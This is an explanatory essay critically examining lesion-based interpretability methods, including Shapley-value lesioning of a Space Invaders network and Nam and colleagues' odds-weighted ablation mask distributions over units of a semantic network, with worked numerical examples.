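The researchers silenced a neuron by cutting all of its incoming and outgoing connections. They tested each single lesion in 512 runs of 16 games, and estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, separately for neurons and for connections. That came to about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

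Silencing input −1 or input −9 did more damage than silencing any other neuron, and silencing neuron 0 made little difference. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. Cutting this connection was much more harmful than silencing neuron 0, which removes the same connection along with the neuron's ten others.

The Shapley values pointed to the connection that explains this. The self-connection had the highest value, and the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative one, although cutting that connection by itself had made no particular difference. The two connections behave much like the units in the reversal table, with the self-connection as unit 1 and the input from −4 as unit 2:

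| Self-connection of neuron 0 | Input from −4 to neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | normal |
| intact | cut | normal |
| cut | intact | badly impaired |
| cut | cut | restored |

Fakhar and Hilgetag then recorded the neurons' activity to find out how this happens. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 drives it strongly, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself, which lets other outputs win. Neuron 4, which depends on input −1, is one of the outputs that win most often. Inputs −1 and −4 tend to move in opposite directions, so neuron 4 loses support when input −4 drives neuron 0 most strongly.

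Without the self-connection, nothing inhibits neuron 0. It becomes overactive and its output exceeds neuron 4's, so the network keeps selecting the "do nothing" action while the aliens shoot at it. Cutting the input from −4 as well removes the excitation, so neuron 0 stays low without any inhibition. Silencing the whole neuron does so little harm because it cuts both connections at once.

Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that this arrangement is wasteful. Evolution added a connection to cancel the harmful input, although removing that input would have been simpler.

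The inhibition explains the ranking of the connections better than the ranking of the neurons. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, and Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection. But silencing a neuron always removes its self-connection and its inputs together, so a neuron-level test never creates the harmful state in which the input remains without the inhibition. Something else, which the account of the two connections doesn't explain, must make neuron 0 useful when other neurons are silent.

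Fakhar and Hilgetag also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. The agreement between the two single-lesion measures is weak evidence that single lesions are reliable, because both measures came from the same lesions and so missed the same interactions.

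These results come from one small network that plays badly. They show that a reversal needs only a few connections and no special mechanism, but not how common reversals are in larger or better trained networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions are better for testing a specific hypothesis about a part than for mapping which parts matter.

### What the average hides

A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over contexts, and the unit may not have that average effect in any of them. In the redundancy table, each unit adds either 0.90 or nothing, which averages to 0.45. Unit 1 has the same Shapley value in both tables, although it is redundant in one and cancels a harmful unit in the other.

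Most of the contexts are also far from the intact network. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so in a network of 19 neurons it comes last in one order out of 19. The change it makes equals the effect of silencing it alone only in those orders. In the others, the network is missing at least one other neuron, and often most of them. The value therefore depends heavily on the behavior of badly damaged networks, which may matter little to someone who only wants to know what the intact network relies on.

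A unit's Shapley value can be zero even when performance depends on that unit. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. With the same numbers as before, performance is 0.95 with both units or neither, and 0.05 with only one. Whichever unit is turned on first lowers performance by 0.90, and the other raises it by 0.90. Each unit's average is therefore 0, the same as for a unit that never does anything. Single ablations would still detect both units, because silencing either one alone lowers performance from 0.95 to 0.05.

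Measuring how pairs interact recovers some of the lost information. Fakhar and Hilgetag compute the Shapley value of two parts treated as one, then subtract the value each part has when the other is silenced. A negative result means that the parts overlap, and a positive result means that they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions.

| Case | Value of unit 1 | Value of unit 2 | Interaction |
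|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.90 |
| Reversal | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 − 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 |
| Both or neither | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 |

In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction was between the self-connection of neuron 0 and the input from −4. The measure takes a lot of computation, so Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 random orders for it. They looked for reversals only among pairs whose interaction lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and affected how many reversals they found. In a network with more than two parts, a pairwise measure also averages over the state of all the other parts, so it can miss an interaction among three parts. Nam and colleagues' ablation mask distribution avoids this averaging by giving every combination its own probability.

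Neither a Shapley value nor an interaction score shows what a unit computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to find the right two connections, but they had to record the neurons and check which action each output stood for to learn that one of the connections suppresses "no action". Jonas and Kording's complaint about lesioning the microprocessor also applies to combined lesions. A transistor's Shapley value for Donkey Kong would take its backups into account, but would not show that the transistor is part of an adder.

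Kording has since worked with Fakhar and Hilgetag on a more detailed version of the analysis. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single performance score with the network's individual outputs, which can be thousands of pixels or words. It then maps how much each unit contributes to every output. This narrows down what a unit affects but doesn't explain how.

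## From masked performance to a probability for each mask

An ordinary ablation study starts with a mask and measures how well the network does the task. Nam and colleagues instead assume the network has done the task correctly and ask which masks are likely to have been in place. Their ablation mask distribution (AMD) gives every mask a probability, which is higher for masks under which the network does the task well. The ISC model's 24 task units allow 2^24, or 16,777,216, masks, and each of the 36 tasks has its own distribution over them.

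The calculation scores the network under each mask, turns each score into a weight, and divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get that mask's probability. The experimenter chooses how to score the network and how to turn scores into weights, and the second choice in particular has a large effect on how important a unit appears.

### Scoring a mask

For a given task, the experimenter multiplies the 24 task activations by the mask and runs the network on all 350 items. Nam and colleagues count a feature as predicted if its output unit is above 0.5. This gives 350 × 2,896 = 1,013,600 yes-or-no predictions per mask, which they compare with the data.

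Very few of the correct answers are "yes". The size task has only 350, if each item has one correct size. A network that outputs "no" every time gets the other 1,013,250 predictions right, so its accuracy is 99.97% even though it never gives an item's size. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, warn about this problem and cite a survey in which about 97% of published results on classifiers were error rates, which have the same flaw.

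Nam and colleagues therefore score present and absent features separately. Sensitivity is the share of present features that the network predicts, and specificity is the share of absent features that it leaves out. The score is their geometric mean:

score = √(sensitivity × specificity).

Accuracy also averages sensitivity and specificity, but it weights each by its number of cases, so specificity gets 99.97% of the weight in the size task. The geometric mean weights them equally and is 0 if either is 0. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) lists the geometric mean among the usual measures for data where the interesting cases are rare.

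The table compares accuracy with this score for some possible outputs in the size task.

| Output | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9997 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| every feature | 0.0003 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the right size for half of the items | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| the right size for every item, plus 1 wrong feature each | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
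| the right size for every item, plus 99 wrong features each | 0.966 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.98 |

A network that outputs nothing has the same accuracy as one that gets every size right but adds one wrong feature per item, because each makes 350 errors. The geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity separates them by giving the silent network 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. The geometric mean also sets the chance level at 0 for every task, because the network was trained on the null task to output nothing by default.

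The last row shows a weakness of the score. A network that answers a question about size with "small, has legs, has eyes, squeaks" and so on has failed to restrict its output to the task. Yet its 99 wrong features barely lower its specificity, because so many features should be off. Hand and colleagues give a similar example from fraud detection. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent and a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, about 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate. A task unit that mainly helps keep irrelevant features off may therefore have little effect on the score.

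### Smoothing the rates

A perfect score causes trouble later, because the weight that Nam and colleagues use divides by 1 minus the score. To prevent division by zero, they estimate sensitivity and specificity with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown rate. With a correct predictions and b incorrect ones, the estimate is the mean of Beta(a + 1, b + 1):

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

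This is equivalent to adding one imaginary correct prediction and one error to the counts. In the size task, a perfect sensitivity of 350 out of 350 becomes 351/352, or 0.997, and a sensitivity of zero becomes 1/352, or 0.003. The silent network's score rises from 0 to about 0.05. Specificity hardly changes because its counts are large.

### Bayes' rule with a uniform prior

Write t for the task, m for the mask and c for a correct performance. The score stands in for P(c | t, m), the probability of a correct performance given the task and the mask. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the mask given the task and a correct performance:

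P(m | t, c) = P(c | t, m) P(m | t) / Σ P(c | t, m′) P(m′ | t),

where the sum runs over all masks m′. P(m | t) is the prior, the probability of the mask before anyone has looked at the performance. Nam and colleagues make the prior uniform, so every mask starts with the same probability, 1/2^24. This number appears in every term and cancels:

P(m | t, c) = P(c | t, m) / Σ P(c | t, m′).

The result is the posterior, the distribution over masks after taking performance into account. Suppose we repeatedly draw a mask at random, run the network on the task once with a chance of success equal to the mask's score, and record the mask only if the network succeeds. After many rounds, each mask's share of the recorded masks approaches its posterior probability.

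Calling the score a probability is slightly inaccurate. The product of sensitivity and specificity is the chance that the network gets both a random present feature and a random absent feature right. The score is the square root of that product, which is a reasonable summary but not the share of any set of predictions that the network got right.

### Replacing the score with its odds

Nam and colleagues found the plain posterior too flat to be useful. On a task with a 50% baseline, a mask that scores 0.95 gets only 1.9 times the weight of one that reduces the network to chance. Since there are millions of masks, the mediocre ones can easily outweigh the good ones. If 1% of masks score 0.95 and the rest score 0.50, the good masks hold only 1.9% of the total probability, so we can learn very little from the distribution about what they have in common.

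Their solution is to weight each mask by the odds of its score, p/(1 − p), instead of the score p. (They call this the "odds-ratio", a term that statisticians usually keep for the ratio between two odds.) The AMD becomes

P(m | t, c) = [p(m) / (1 − p(m))] / Σ [p(m′) / (1 − p(m′))].

A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 and a score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the ratio of the weights rises from 1.9 to 19. The good masks in the example, which make up 1% of all masks, now hold 16% of the probability. If each answer is correct with probability p, the odds are the average number of correct answers before the first mistake.

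Using the odds partly corrects the weakness in the score. In the size task, with smoothing, a perfect output scores 0.999 and the output with 99 wrong features per item scores 0.981. The plain posterior gives them almost equal weight. Their odds are about 700 and 53, so using the odds gives the perfect output 13 times as much weight.

The example with a 50% baseline makes the plain posterior look worse than it would be in the ISC model, where the chance level is 0. Even with smoothing, total failure in the size task scores only 0.05, so the plain posterior would already favour a mask scoring 0.95 over one that fails completely by about 18 to 1. In this model, the odds are needed mainly to separate good masks from mediocre ones.

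Odds also make the smoothing matter more than one might expect. A perfect output has odds of about 700 in a task with 350 present features, but about 7,000 in a task with 3,500, because the imaginary error is a smaller share of the cases. A perfect mask therefore gets 37 times the weight of a mask with a score of 0.95 in the smaller task, and about 370 times the weight in the larger one. When many masks are nearly perfect, a difference between two tasks' distributions could partly reflect how many features each task has.

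### Marginal probability and unit importance

To get from masks back to units, Nam and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the masks that keep a given unit. The sum is the unit's marginal probability:

P(mᵢ = 1 | t, c) = Σ mᵢ P(m | t, c),

where mᵢ is the mask's entry for unit i. It is near 1 for a unit that the network needs and near 0 for one that interferes. For an incidental unit it is near 0.5, because the masks that keep the unit do no better than the masks that silence it.

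Entropy measures how uncertain the mask's entry for the unit is. With p now standing for the marginal probability and logarithms to base 2, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Unit importance is 1 − H, so it is 0 for a unit that is equally likely to be kept or removed and 1 for a unit that is always kept or always removed. Importance doesn't distinguish needed units from interfering ones, but whether the marginal probability is above or below 0.5 does.

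Suppose a layer has two units, and the network scores 0.95 whenever unit 1 is running and 0.05 whenever it is silent, regardless of unit 2. These scores correspond to odds of 19 and 1/19.

| Mask | Score | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 19 | 0.4986 |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 19 | 0.4986 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.0014 |
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.0014 |

Unit 1 has a marginal probability of 0.997, an entropy of 0.03 and an importance of 0.97. Unit 2 has a marginal probability of 0.5 and an importance of 0. A unit's activation affects these values only through its effect on the score, so unit 2 would have the same values even if it were the most active unit in the layer.

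Importance rises slowly for small effects. A unit whose presence always doubles the odds has a marginal probability of 2/3 and an importance of only 0.08. If its presence quadruples the odds, its importance is 0.28. A unit with low importance can therefore still make a real but moderate contribution.

The marginal probability, like a Shapley value, depends on how a unit behaves in many combinations. But the AMD gives most of its weight to masks under which the network works, so badly damaged networks affect a unit's importance less than they affect its Shapley value. This weighting doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

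### Redundant units and joint entropy

When either of two units is enough on its own, three of the four masks score 0.95 and only the mask that silences both scores 0.05. The three good masks each have a probability of 0.333, and the fourth has about 0.001. Each unit is kept in two of the three good masks, so its marginal probability is 0.67 and its importance is 0.08. This is better than single ablations, which show no effect at all, but 0.08 is easy to dismiss, and a unit that merely doubles the odds has the same importance.

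The full distribution still contains what the marginal probabilities lose. Its joint entropy measures the uncertainty about the whole mask:

H(m | t, c) = −Σ P(m | t, c) log P(m | t, c).

If the mask entries are independent of one another, the joint entropy equals the sum of the units' own entropies. Otherwise it is smaller. Each redundant unit has an entropy of 0.92 bits, for a sum of 1.84. The joint entropy is 1.59, close to log 3, because there are three good masks. Nam and colleagues express the gap as a proportion,

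ΔH = 1 − (joint entropy) / (sum of the units' entropies),

which is 13% here. The drop comes from the fact that silencing unit 1 all but guarantees that a successful mask keeps unit 2.

The same calculation gives the following results for the other two-unit cases, scoring every success 0.95 and every failure 0.05. In the reversal case, unit 1 prevents the harm that unit 2 would do.

| Case | Marginal probabilities | Importances | Sum of entropies | Joint entropy | ΔH |
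|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one needed, one incidental | 0.997, 0.50 | 0.97, 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0% |
| redundancy | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.08, 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 13% |
| reversal | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 13% |
| both or neither | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 49% |

In the last case, where the network works with both units or with neither, both units have an importance of 0 and a Shapley value of 0. Joint entropy clearly shows that the units interact, but it doesn't show what kind of interaction it is. Redundancy and reversal have the same ΔH, so they can only be told apart by the probabilities of the individual masks.

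ΔH also becomes less sensitive as backups multiply. When any one of three units is enough, each has an importance of about 0.015 and ΔH is only 5%. Incidental units lower ΔH further, because each adds a full bit to both the joint entropy and the sum. In a layer of 24 with one redundant pair and 22 incidental units, ΔH falls to about 1%. A small ΔH for a whole layer therefore does not rule out strong interactions between particular units.

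Joint entropy also summarizes how much of the layer a task depends on. Each incidental unit doubles the number of masks that work, which adds one bit, while a strongly needed unit adds almost nothing. A task that depends on few units therefore has high entropy. Redundant units also keep the entropy high, because the network can succeed without any particular one of them.

### Whether the result is still a posterior

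When the odds replace the score, the AMD is still written P(m | t, c), but it is no longer the probability of a mask given a correct performance. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026), a theoretical paper about distributions of this kind, gives a test that shows why. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the weights of all the possible outcomes must add up to the same total for every hypothesis (here, each mask). The plain score passes, since the weights for "correct" and "incorrect" are p and 1 − p, which always add up to 1. The odds do not pass. If the weight for "correct" is p/(1 − p), the natural weight for "incorrect" is (1 − p)/p, and these add up to about 19.05 for a mask with a score of 0.95 but to 2 for a mask with a score of 0.50.

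Here c is supposed to mean "the network did the task correctly". Dividing all the odds by the largest of them would give numbers that could be called probabilities, but of a different event.

McAlinn and Takanashi call a distribution that fails this test a "decision posterior". It can still be a sensible way to spread weight over options, given a default distribution and a measure of how good each option is. The general form is the default multiplied by exp(−ηL), where L is a loss and η sets how strongly the distribution favours low losses. The AMD fits this form if the default is uniform, the loss is minus the log-odds, and η is 1. Among all distributions over masks, it then maximises the sum of average log-odds and entropy (measured with natural logarithms). The first term is higher when masks that work get more probability, and the second is higher when the probability is more spread out.

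The analyst has to choose the sharpness of a decision posterior, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating the probability model fixes it. The table shows how this choice affects a single unit when the network scores 0.95 with the unit and 0.50 without it.

| Weight | Ratio of weights | Marginal probability | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| score | 1.9 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| square root of the odds (η = 0.5) | 4.4 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
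| odds (η = 1) | 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| square of the odds (η = 2) | 361 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

The unit's importance ranges from 0.07 to 0.97 across the rows, even though the network and the ablation results are the same in each. An importance of 0.71 therefore means little by itself. Comparing units under the same weighting is safer. The sign of the effect is also safer to rely on, because for a single unit all four weightings put the marginal probability on the same side of 0.5.

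The weighting also determines what counts as an interaction. Suppose each of two units multiplies the odds by 4, whether or not the other is ablated. The scores are then 0.50 with neither unit, 0.80 with one and 0.94 with both. Weighting the masks by odds makes their entries independent, so ΔH is 0. Weighting them by score makes the units look partly redundant, because the second unit adds less to the score than the first.

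### Reasons for choosing the odds

Nam and colleagues argue that odds suit a network of sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit with input x outputs p = σ(x), and the log-odds of p are x, so they say that the odds measure a mask's effect on the sigmoid's input. This is exact for a single output unit. But the score summarises about a million outputs after a threshold has turned each into a yes or no, and no unit has the log-odds of the score as its input. The odds are therefore a natural choice of scale, but not necessarily the right one.

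Their other argument for the odds is that the results agree better with other measures of the network than those from the plain score. For each pair of tasks, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the two AMDs, which is the smallest average number of mask entries one has to flip to turn one distribution into the other. They then compared these distances with the cosine similarity of the two tasks' activations. The rank correlation was 0.89 when they used the odds and 0.66 when they used the plain score.

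This is odd evidence for a method designed to find what activations don't show. Cosine similarity mixes relevant and incidental activity, and a weighting that agreed with it perfectly would add no information. Nam and colleagues answer that cosine similarity is a reasonable standard in a network as simple as the ISC model, where they expected and found little interaction between units. But they measured the interaction with the ΔH of the odds-weighted AMD, so this finding relies on the weighting it is meant to support. The AMDs' distances also agreed well with each other under the plain score, and the activation measures agreed well with each other too. The comparison therefore shows that the plain posterior gives different results from the activations, but not that those results are wrong.

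The check against learning order is better, because it uses a fact about training rather than another measure of the finished network's activations. Nam and colleagues reasoned that, because of the null task, the network has to push many units away from zero to learn its first tasks. It can learn later tasks with smaller changes to existing representations, so those tasks may rely on fewer units. If so, the entropy of a task's AMD should be related to when the network began to learn the task. The entropy followed the learning order when the AMD was computed from the odds, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.7, but not when it was computed from the plain score.

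A rank correlation depends only on the order of the tasks, not on how far apart they are, so the plain posterior's flatness can't by itself explain the failure unless the differences between tasks became too small to estimate reliably. Otherwise, the plain posterior must have put the tasks in a different order. That counts in favour of the odds, although activity also follows the learning order to some extent, so the check isn't completely independent of activity. The check also used ten copies of a single model and compared the odds with only one alternative. Nam and colleagues say that their measures are hard to validate and need more work to connect them with things one can observe.

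Nam and colleagues also considered a binomial likelihood, which treats each of the 1,013,600 predictions as a separate trial. This would keep the method Bayesian but make the distribution far too sharp. If a mask's weight were the chance of getting every prediction right, a mask with 99.99% accuracy would get about 10^44 times the weight of one with 99.98% accuracy, even though they differ by only about 100 errors per million predictions. They describe a result in which a few nearly perfect masks share practically all the probability equally. The binomial also assumes independent trials, which is doubtful because a mask that causes an error about one animal will often cause the same error about similar animals.

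The number of trials, k, can also be set between one and a million. If the score p is accepted as a probability, the chance of k correct answers in a row is p^k, which is an ordinary likelihood for any fixed k. With k = 5, this likelihood favours a score of 0.95 over 0.50 by about as much as the odds, p/(1 − p), do.

| Scores compared | Plain score | Five correct in a row | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
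| 0.95 and 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.999 and 0.95 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

So the need for a sharper distribution doesn't by itself justify leaving Bayes' rule. Unlike Bayes' rule, weighting masks by their odds separates nearly perfect masks from good ones, while making little distinction between bad masks. This helps show which units the network needs to do a task almost without error. For a study of which units let it do the task at all, the probability of five correct answers in a row might be the better weight, and some units could rank differently under the two weights.

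## What the masks revealed in a semantic network

Nam and colleagues computed the odds-weighted distribution for each of the 36 tasks in each of their ten trained copies of the ISC model. This gave them 360 distributions over masks and 8,640 values of unit importance, one for every combination of unit, task and copy. Most of their results are correlations between mask-based and activation-based measures. A high correlation suggests that the masks measure something real about the network, but also that recording the activations would have worked almost as well.

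### Active units with low importance

A unit's importance generally rose with its activation (correlation 0.661), but many highly active units had low importance. Nam and colleagues interpret these as units that the network activates but doesn't strictly need.

They don't give a count, and the correlation could hold even if there were many such units. Suppose half of the units are nearly off and have an importance of 0, because zeroing them changes almost nothing. The other half are nearly on, and 60% of these are equally important while 40% are incidental. The correlation is then 0.65. All of it arises because zeroing barely affects the quiet units, since activation doesn't predict importance at all among the active ones.

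Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe this problem in language models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They treat each ablation as a dose whose size, when a component is set to zero, depends on the data rather than the experimenter's choice. A unit's measured importance in the ISC model therefore combines how much activation the mask removed with how sensitive the task is to that unit. Changing every unit's activation by the same small amount would separate the two.

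An active unit with low importance isn't necessarily incidental, either. Two units that back each other up have an importance of only 0.08 each, so some of these units could be each other's backups. Silencing them all together would test this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a similar but strict standard for the components of a language model's weights, requiring that any combination of the components labelled unimportant can be removed. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method draws some masks at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The ISC study would need no search, because it already has a score for every mask.

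### How many units a task relies on

To measure how widely a task is spread over a layer, Nam and colleagues add up the importance of the layer's 24 units. They compare this total with the usual measure, the sum of the activations (the L1-norm). The correlation was 0.922, much higher than for single units.

The two results are compatible. Suppose one task has 10 active units, 6 of them needed, and another has 15 active units, 9 of them needed. Summed activation then predicts summed importance perfectly, even though 40% of the active units in each task are incidental. The sum doesn't show which ones. Quiet units also contribute little to either total, so the agreement is again partly due to ablating units by setting them to zero.

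If the units were independent draws with the same correlation of 0.66, their totals would still correlate at 0.66. The rise to 0.92 suggests that some tasks make the whole layer both more active and more important than other tasks do.

Nam and colleagues favor summed importance because it has a causal interpretation, which a sum of activations cannot have. The importance measure also identifies which units matter. But someone who only wants to rank tasks by how much of the layer they use would usually get much the same ranking from summed activation.

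Summed importance can also fail as a measure of spread. Suppose a network scores 0.95 when all of n units are on and 0.05 when any is off. The total importance is 0.97 for one such unit and 3.8 for five, but only 0.5 for ten. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten units, so the failing masks together outweigh the successful one, though each has little weight. A task that needs every one of many units could then appear to need almost none. The correlation of 0.922 suggests that this rarely happened in the ISC model, and with a nearly perfect score, the higher odds would delay the problem until the task needed more units.

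### Dependencies between units

On average, dependencies between mask entries accounted for 4.62% of the entropy (ΔH). Nam and colleagues conclude that the task representations are "predominantly modular" and rely little on interactions, as one might expect from a simple feed-forward network.

A value of this size is less reassuring than it looks. The table shows ΔH for three invented layers of 24 units, again with success scored as 0.95 and failure as 0.05.

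| What the task requires | Incidental units | ΔH |
|---|---|---|
| at least one unit from each of 4 pairs | 16 | 4.1% |
| at least one unit from each of 5 pairs | 14 | 5.1% |
| all of 10 units | 14 | 5.5% |

In these layers, between eight and ten units interact strongly, and their effects are far from modular. This is hard to see from ΔH because the incidental units dilute it. The ISC model may well have few interactions, but an average of 4.62% isn't enough to establish that. The probabilities of masks on particular pairs of units would be better evidence.

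### The order in which the network learned its tasks

Nam and colleagues expected that the first tasks the network learned would rely on the most units, because the null task forces those tasks to push units away from zero. If so, the mask distributions of early tasks should have lower entropy.

The researchers ranked the tasks by when each one's accuracy first rose above 0%, then compared this ranking with three measures of the finished network. The table gives the absolute rank correlations.

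| Measure of the finished network | Correlation with learning order |
|---|---|
| sum of the units' entropies | 0.746 |
| joint entropy | 0.708 |
| summed activation | 0.573 |

This is the study's best evidence that the masks provide information the activations don't. Summed importance is 24 minus the sum of the units' entropies, so the first and last rows compare summed importance with summed activation. The two measures correlate at 0.922, but summed importance, the causal measure, is clearly closer to the learning order. A rough calculation from the three correlations suggests that, among tasks with equal summed importance, those with more total activation were learned later. (The partial correlation is about −0.45, if the published figures can be combined this way.) The extra activity would then be incidental and would make summed activation a worse guide to the learning order.

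Joint entropy accounts for dependencies between units, but it matched the learning order slightly less well than the sum of the units' individual entropies, which ignores them. The learning order therefore provides no evidence that the dependencies matter.

Nam and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each reached a given accuracy, and the link began to weaken once they raised that threshold to around 15%. They infer that the entropies reflect how the network first allocates units to tasks more than how it later refines their values. If accuracy here is the same score as elsewhere, 15% is still very early in learning, because with specificity close to 1, a score of 0.15 means that the network finds only about 2% of the features that are present.

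It makes sense for the link to fade after that. Giallanza and colleagues describe how semantic networks learn broad distinctions quickly and subtle ones later. Once a task's units have switched on its broadest features, further progress probably depends on how well the item and context-dependent layers tell items apart, which masks on the task layer don't measure.

The correlation may have another explanation. A task's accuracy leaves 0% as soon as the network gets one present feature right, which is easier if the task has common features. The size task asks whether a thing is larger than a folding chair, so at least one of its answers must apply to a large share of the items. A task about social artifacts includes features such as being the subject of *Moby Dick*, which apply to very few items. The number of present features also affects the mask distribution because the scores are smoothed.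 Tasks with many present features might therefore start improving early and have low entropy even if the hypothesis about the null task is wrong. Comparing tasks with similar numbers of features would help separate the two explanations.

### Inferring the task from the mask

Suppose someone knows which units were silenced while the network did a task correctly, but not which task it was. Nam and colleagues call working out the task "reverse inference", and use Bayes' rule for it:

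P(t | m, c) = P(m | t, c) P(t | c) / Σ P(m | t′, c) P(t′ | c),

where the sum runs over all 36 tasks. If the tasks are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about the task is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. The normalised mutual information is the share of this uncertainty that the mask removes:

1 − H(t | m, c) / H(t | c).

The whole mask removed 82.6% of the uncertainty about the task on average, or 4.27 bits, leaving 0.90 bits, slightly less than the uncertainty between two equally likely tasks. A single unit removed about 4.21%, or 0.22 bits. Nam and colleagues conclude that single units encode little about particular tasks, that the network relies on ensembles of units, and that the units are polysemantic, meaning each contributes to several tasks.

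The difference between 4.21% for a single mask entry and 82.6% for the whole mask is not, on its own, evidence that the units carry information mainly in combination. Twenty-four entries at 4.21% each add up to 101%, which is more than enough to account for the 82.6% even if some of their information overlaps. If the entries are independent of one another within each task, the whole mask can never provide more information than the sum of its entries.

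This addition isn't quite legitimate, however, because of how the paper defines the figure for a single unit. Its formula includes a factor that drops every mask in which the unit is silenced. With equally likely tasks, it simplifies to

P(t | unit i kept, c) = pᵢ(t) / Σ pᵢ(t′),

where pᵢ(t) is the unit's marginal probability for task t. The result is what one learns from hearing that the unit was kept. Ordinary mutual information, which is what one can add up across independent clues, averages over both possibilities, kept and silenced. The two can be very different, as the next table shows for idealised units with a marginal probability of 1 where they are needed, 0.5 where they are incidental and 0 where they interfere.

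| Unit's role across the 36 tasks | Uncertainty removed if kept | Average over kept and silenced |
|---|---|---|
| needed for 1, incidental to 35 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| needed for 18, incidental to 18 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| needed for all 36 | 0% | 0% |
| incidental to all 36 | 0% | 0% |
| needed for 18, interfering with 18 | 19% | 19% |
| needed for 1, interfering with 35 | 100% | 3.5% |

The entropy drop gets around this. A whole mask can carry more information than the sum of its entries only if the entries depend on one another within a task, and the excess can't be larger than the entropy drop due to those dependencies. That drop is 4.62% of at most 24 bits, or at most about 1.1 bits. The individual entries must therefore contribute a total of at least 3.2 of the mask's 4.27 bits, or about three quarters. Interactions between entries might contribute the rest, but they needn't contribute any.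 The network does rely on ensembles in the sense that no single unit identifies a task, but most of the information is the sum of many small contributions.

The low figure for single units is also weak evidence of polysemanticity. In the table, a unit that the network needs for just one task removes 0.3% of the uncertainty, although it is as specialised as a needed unit can be. A unit that does nothing in any task removes none. A unit reaches 100% only if it is needed for one task and harmful to all the others, which is a strange requirement for specialisation.

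If Nam and colleagues calculated the 4.21% figure with the formula as printed, then, although they don't discuss it, a typical unit interferes with some tasks. Interference here means that the masks that work for those tasks usually remove the unit. Under the formula, learning that a unit was kept could remove at most about 1.7% of the uncertainty if its marginal probability never fell below 0.5. A figure of 4.21% requires a marginal probability of a third or less for at least one task. If they used ordinary mutual information instead, the figure could arise without interference.

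A more direct way to test whether tasks share units is to find the units that matter for one task and disable them during another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with neurons in language models. It selects the 0.1% of neurons that seem most critical for a source task, then runs the model on a target task with those neurons set to the values they would have on a different input. A drop in accuracy on the target task suggests that the two tasks share resources. The ISC study's mask scores would allow the same kind of test with units set to zero, since each mask has a score for all 36 tasks.

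### Comparing tasks by their masks

Similar tasks should have similar representations in this model. Giallanza and colleagues give the example of judging how dangerous and how fast something is. Both judgments draw on the same related properties, such as being loud and hard, so representing the two tasks alike may be efficient.

Distances between activations can be misleading about which units tasks need. If one task has activations of (0.9, 0.9) on two units and another has (0.9, 0.1), their cosine similarity is 0.78. But if both tasks need the first unit equally and neither needs the second, their mask distributions are identical.

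Nam and colleagues compare mask distributions in two ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log [P(m) / Q(m)],

summed over all masks. It depends on the direction of the comparison, so they average the two directions. It considers only how much probability each mask has under the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how many entries differ between the masks.

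Suppose a layer has two units. For each of three tasks, one mask has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The most probable mask is (1, 1) for task A, (1, 0) for task B and (0, 0) for task C.

| Pair | KL divergence, in bits | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 6.3 | 1.92 |

B and C are equally far from A in KL divergence, but C is twice as far as B in Wasserstein distance because C's most probable mask differs from A's on both units.

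Across pairs of tasks in the ISC model, Wasserstein distance had a rank correlation of 0.73 with KL divergence and 0.89 with the cosine similarity of the activations. Both measures placed "lexical expressions" (as in "the birds and the bees") close to "synonyms", and "related actions" close to "external features". Nam and colleagues call these similarities intuitive, although the second is less obvious than the first.

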